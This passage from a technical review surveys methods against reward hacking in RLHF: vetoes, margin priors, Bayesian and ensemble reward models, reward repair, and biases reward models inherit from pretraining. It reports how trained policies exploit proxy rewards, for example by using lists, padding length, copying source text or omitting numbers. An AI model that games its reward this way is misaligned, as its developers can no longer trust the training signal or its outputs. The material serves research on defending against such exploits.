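Correctness was the obvious anchor in these experiments. For cases where the choice is less clear, Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each criterion alone and choosing the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an exploitable reward moves the policy towards responses it would almost never have given before. The method picked correctness every time, and the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did.

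But this method would also choose a criterion that provides no training signal. A reward that is the same for all responses, such as one that no response ever earns, has zero variance and produces no policy updates. Li and colleagues do warn that small policy movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A developer could guard against useless anchors by also requiring that the score on the criterion improves during its trial run.

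### Vetoes

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that a detector for a known exploit works better when it only subtracts reward than when it adds reward for passing. They trained image generators on a reward model of human preferences together with checklists of what each prompt asks for. Among 205 failures of an early version, the two recurring patterns were garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style.

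Let $z$ be an image's preference score, standardized so that the average is 0, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The veto replaces $z$ with

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0).$$

An image with a detected exploit loses any positive preference score but keeps a negative one. Images that pass the exploit check get no bonus. The simplified example below compares this rule with one that adds 1 point for passing.

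| Image | Preference score | With a bonus for passing | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with garbled text | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Good and clean | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull and clean | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The bonus is too small to put the good image first, and it gives the dull one a positive score. A larger bonus would fix the order but would make satisfying the detector a goal in itself. The veto puts the good image first without creating that goal. But it still ranks the garbled image above the dull one, so a policy that can't yet produce good clean images may keep using the exploit.

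Ban and colleagues compared the two approaches on FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, using a language model to judge how often the trained version beat the original. With their own preference model, the win rate was 63.5% for the veto and 52.6% for the additive version. With PickScore, a public preference model, the win rates were 57.1% and 41.9%, so adding the detector's output as a reward made the generator worse in that case.

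Detectors also need to be limited to relevant prompts, because photorealism is only a fault if the prompt asks for something else. Restricting each veto this way raised the win rate from 55.9% to 63.5% with the first preference model and made almost no difference with PickScore.

However, training without any detectors did about as well as training with vetoes, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The two runs failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave 66.0% and 62.6%, better than either alone. Each configuration was trained only once, and the figures come from the best of five checkpoints, so small differences mean little. The evidence favours vetoes over bonuses, but it doesn't show that vetoes alone improve the result.

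A veto also fails in different cases from a gate. A gate withholds extra reward until a response passes a check, so it requires a trustworthy test of success. A veto leaves the reward in place until a detector finds a fault, so it can work without such a test, but any exploit without a detector keeps its full reward.

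## Priors, ensembles and inherited preferences

A developer who can't list the exploits to veto may still have beliefs about which rewards are plausible, for instance that nearly identical answers deserve similar scores. Statisticians call such a belief a prior. The developer can build it into the training loss, or train several reward models and treat them as samples of the rewards that fit the data. Every reward model also has a prior that its developer did not choose, because it starts as a pretrained language model.

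### Limits on score margins

To stop the Bradley-Terry loss from widening score gaps indefinitely, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, add a term that pushes back as the gap $\Delta$ approaches a limit $\Delta^*$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\log\sigma(\Delta^*-\Delta),\qquad \Delta^*=\frac{\beta_1}{s+0.001}+\beta_3.$$

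$s$ is the similarity of the two responses, measured either by the ratio of their lengths or by comparing their meanings with BERT, an older language model. The two terms of the loss balance when the gap is half the limit. With the best settings for the meaning-based measure ($\beta_1=20$, $\beta_3=-15$), this happens at a gap of 2.5 for a pair with $s=1$ and 12.5 for a pair with $s=0.5$. A gap of 2.5 still implies 92% confidence in the preference, so this is a mild prior.

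After PPO training, GPT-4 compared the policies' outputs with reference answers:

| Limit on the gap | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Random for each pair | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Same for every pair | 60.7% | 52.2% |
| Based on length ratio | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Based on meaning | 62.6% | 72.5% |

Limits that ignored similarity did little for dialogue and badly hurt the summaries, so narrower gaps alone don't explain the gains in the last two rows. Those gains are small, and with 805 dialogue prompts, sampling error alone could produce a difference of 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also didn't track a gold reward during optimization, so the experiment can't show whether the limits delay overoptimization. The limit based on length also allows the widest gaps for pairs with very different lengths, where a reward model can most easily reward length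 instead of quality.

### Uncertainty about the weights

A margin limit acts only on the training pairs. A Bayesian reward model also estimates how uncertain its score is for any new response. It starts from a prior over the weights, usually a normal distribution around zero with precision $\lambda$, and combines this with the preference data. The exact result is intractable, so researchers use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is

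$$\Sigma=(H+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. Weights that the data pin down have high curvature and little remaining uncertainty. The variance of a response's score is then

$$\Lambda(x,y)=\nabla r(x,y)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla r(x,y),$$

where $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. For a linear head on fixed features, the gradient is just $\phi(x,y)$, and the formula closely resembles the earlier error bound for linear heads.

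Suppose $\lambda=1$, and the two responses differ by one unit of feature A in 400 training pairs and by one unit of feature B in only 4. If the model's predicted preference probabilities are all near 0.5, each pair adds about 0.25 to the precision of the relevant weight, so the precision is about 101 for A's weight and 2 for B's. Adding three units of A then changes the score by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 2.1 for three units of B.

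With a linear head, averaging over this uncertainty does not change the policy's updates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the average advantage over all plausible heads equals the advantage under the trained head. To affect the updates, the uncertainty has to enter in some other way, for instance as a penalty.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's adapter weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. This gave them a variance $\Lambda$ for each reward $r$, and they tried penalizing the reward by the standard deviation, $r-k\sqrt{\Lambda}$, and by the variance, $r-k\Lambda$. They tested both with best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, using a proxy with 70 million parameters and a gold model with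 7 billion. Without a penalty, the gold reward fell at high KL divergence. Both penalties helped considerably, and the variance penalty did slightly better, mainly at lower KL.

The two penalties differ more at extreme feature values. In the example above, if feature A has a weight of 1 and $k=1$, the standard deviation penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward per unit of A. The penalized score still rises linearly, so a policy would push A as high as it can. The variance penalty grows with the square of A, so the penalized score starts to fall after about 50 units. Both penalties are small at moderate values for a bias that hundreds of training pairs support, because the model has little uncertainty about it.

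A prior can also apply to the features. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from non-negative factors, with a prior that favours using few of them. They report substantially less overoptimization than with strong baselines.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

Sometimes the prior is a complete reward function that somebody wrote by hand and that is mostly right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps such a function and learns a correction $g$ from preferences between trajectories, meaning full runs of behaviour:

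$$\hat r=r_{\text{proxy}}+g.$$

Let $\mathcal D^+$ contain the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly and $\mathcal D^-$ the others. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r)+\lambda_1\,\underset{\mathcal D^+}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\mathcal D^-}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

The first penalty discourages changes where the original reward works. The second affects how the method corrects a mistake. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a trajectory that blocks a highway ramp and 4 to one that lets cars merge, and a person prefers the one that lets cars merge. The preference loss alone doesn't favour lowering the 10 over raising the 4, but the second penalty does. Lowering a score is usually safer, because raising one can create a new peak for the policy to exploit.

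The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, so the comparisons cover whatever exploit the policy has just found. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, for a given number of preferences in the Traffic, Pandemic, Glucose and Tomato tasks described earlier. Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary preference loss made returns lower and less stable in every task.

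A simulator generated the preferences from the true reward, which made the test easier than it would be with human feedback. Optimizing the repaired reward for longer gave the same or better results in Traffic and Pandemic, but performance eventually deteriorated in Glucose. The correction had removed the exploits that the policy found during the repair, but the policy evidently found others when it trained for longer.

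### Three scores, three rules

An ensemble is a cruder way to represent uncertainty. The developer trains several reward models on the same preferences and combines their scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. Coste and colleagues compared the mean $\bar r$, the lowest score, and a variance-penalized score,

$$\bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

With three members and $\lambda=0.5$, the rules can give the following results:

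| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Bad, overrated by one member | 6, 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | −2.33 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 4, 4.5, 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.42 |

The mean ranks both bad responses above the good one. The other two rules correct the first mistake but not the second, because the members agree on it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula,

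$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula gives the score that results when an adversary shifts weight towards the ensemble members that give low scores, subject to a penalty scaled by $\beta$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean score and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Robust optimization over correlated proxies uses a similar adversary, with a much wider choice of rewards.

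At $\beta=1$, the formula gives the second response −0.03. The variance penalty gives it −2.33, which is below every member's score, so no weighted average of those scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of the distribution from a few scores. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

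### What ensembles gained

Coste and colleagues used five reward models with the same pretrained backbone and training data, differing only in the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the training examples. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the two conservative rules showed no overoptimization. Averaging the models' rewards also avoided it with clean labels, but not when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones.

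Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within each size, and fine-tuned each model five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

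On ordinary test pairs for summaries and dialogue, the reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run also overrated each other's top choices.

In best-of-n on Reddit, summaries chosen by the average single reward model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3% of comparisons with the starting policy. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score eventually fell for most single models and for many ensembles from one run. For ensembles from different runs, it fell only when the members were the smallest size. However, the evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences,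 and a separate evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more hacking.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that no ensemble prevented, even with members from different pretraining runs. Assistant policies learned to answer in lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists, but after training, about half of the policies' responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied far more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries avoided errors by becoming shorter and leaving out numbers.

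Ensemble members that share a pretraining run start from identical features, so they make similar mistakes. Pretraining them with different seeds removes only part of this overlap, since they still have the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data. For example, the preference data slightly favoured copying, and every member could learn this bias. On inputs far from the data, the members then extrapolate in the same direction, and their agreement looks like confidence.

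Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for averaged ensembles. As an ensemble gains members drawn independently from the same training procedure, the gold reward of its optimal policy approaches that of the policy optimal for the procedure's average reward. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of members. If each member overrates lists by 2 points, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 members reduces the noise to 0.1, but the ensemble still overrates lists by 2 points.

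Penalizing disagreement doesn't help with this either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robots after discounting rewards where value estimates or simulated annotators disagree. But the method explicitly assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high, and the shared exploits in the T5 experiments violate that assumption.

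### One backbone, many readings

Much of the later work aims to make ensembles cheaper. In Xue's *PIRA* (2025), a single reward model scores each response under $K$ differently worded instructions to judge it. For each instruction, the scalar head runs $M$ times with random dropout, which switches off some of its inputs. The final score is the average of all the results:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g^{(\delta_m)}\big(h(t_k,x,y)\big).$$

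Here $h$ is the backbone, $t_k$ an instruction, and $g^{(\delta_m)}$ the head with dropout rate $\delta_m$. Xue used 6 instructions and 12 dropout runs. The dropout runs add about 7% to the computing time, but the instructions multiply it by six.

With LLaMA3-8B on a cleaned set of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 75.5%. Most of the gain came from adding an instruction, which raised accuracy to 73.0% before any averaging. Across six datasets, the full method averaged 69.8%, compared with 69.3% for averaging the weights of several training checkpoints with the same kind of instructions.

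The dropout average may add even less than it seems to. If the head is a single linear layer, the average converges on the score without dropout, so it mainly removes noise that dropout introduced. Plain averages also can't penalize disagreement among the scores they combine.

In a PPO run with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gold reward rose and then fell with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with PIRA. But the KL divergence stayed much lower with PIRA, so weaker optimization could explain part of the difference.

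### The prior nobody chose

PIRA's instructions help because the backbone already associates them with judging. Pretraining also gives a reward model less desirable associations. To look for these, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

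Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-token answer, which guarantees finding the highest-scoring one, as sampling can't. The reward models disagreed widely, even those from the same developer. They also tended to overrate common tokens, and some gave very low scores to words for identity groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may have caused these low scores, which would mean they came from the preference data rather than pretraining.

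Other differences followed the base model. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preferences, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern with 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "friends"). For the "greatest thing" prompts, reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

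The same split appeared in the language models' token probabilities before any reward training. The researchers treated Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the trained one, so the log-ratio of their probabilities could serve as an implicit reward. They weighted this reward by the tokens' average probability so that very rare tokens wouldn't dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes.

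Experiments with Llama and Gemma reward models, trained with identical settings, tested whether preference data could remove the difference between them. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. On a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs.

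Preferring love to freedom is hardly an error, and nobody in these experiments trained a policy to exploit the difference. But the results show that when the preference data contain little information about a question, the base model's associations can determine which answer scores highest. Optimization then selects that answer.

### Preserving the pretrained features

Some developers deliberately preserve these associations. A new scalar head starts with random weights, so its early updates can damage useful features in the backbone. Hidden-state regularization counters this by keeping the layer that predicts the next token and training both outputs together. In outline, the loss is

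$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ rises if the hidden vectors become less useful for generating text, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. After training, only the scalar head provides the reward. The Generalizable Reward Models of 2024 use this design, and three of the ten models in the token search belong to that family. Xue takes a simpler precaution for the same reason, training the backbone with a learning rate 500 times smaller than the head's.

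There is a good case for protecting the features, because explicit reward models generalize to new wordings through their hidden representations, and much of large proxy reward models' resistance to overoptimization probably comes from pretraining.

But the regularizer can't distinguish useful features from unwanted associations. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of the Generalizable Reward Model, even after training on more than 630,000 preferences, several times the number that had largely closed the gap in their own runs. The training data and procedure also differed from theirs, so this doesn't prove that the regularizer preserved the bias. They call for more targeted experiments.

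Pretrained features probably reduce the number of errors, but make the remaining errors more alike across reward models with the same base. This suggests building ensembles from different model families, such as Llama and Gemma, rather than from different seeds. Taking the lowest score in such an ensemble would require the models' scores to share a zero point, which preference pairs don't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in every training pair.

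Shared pretraining may also have inflated the gold reward in the PIRA run, where the proxy and the gold model both came from the Qwen2.5 family.
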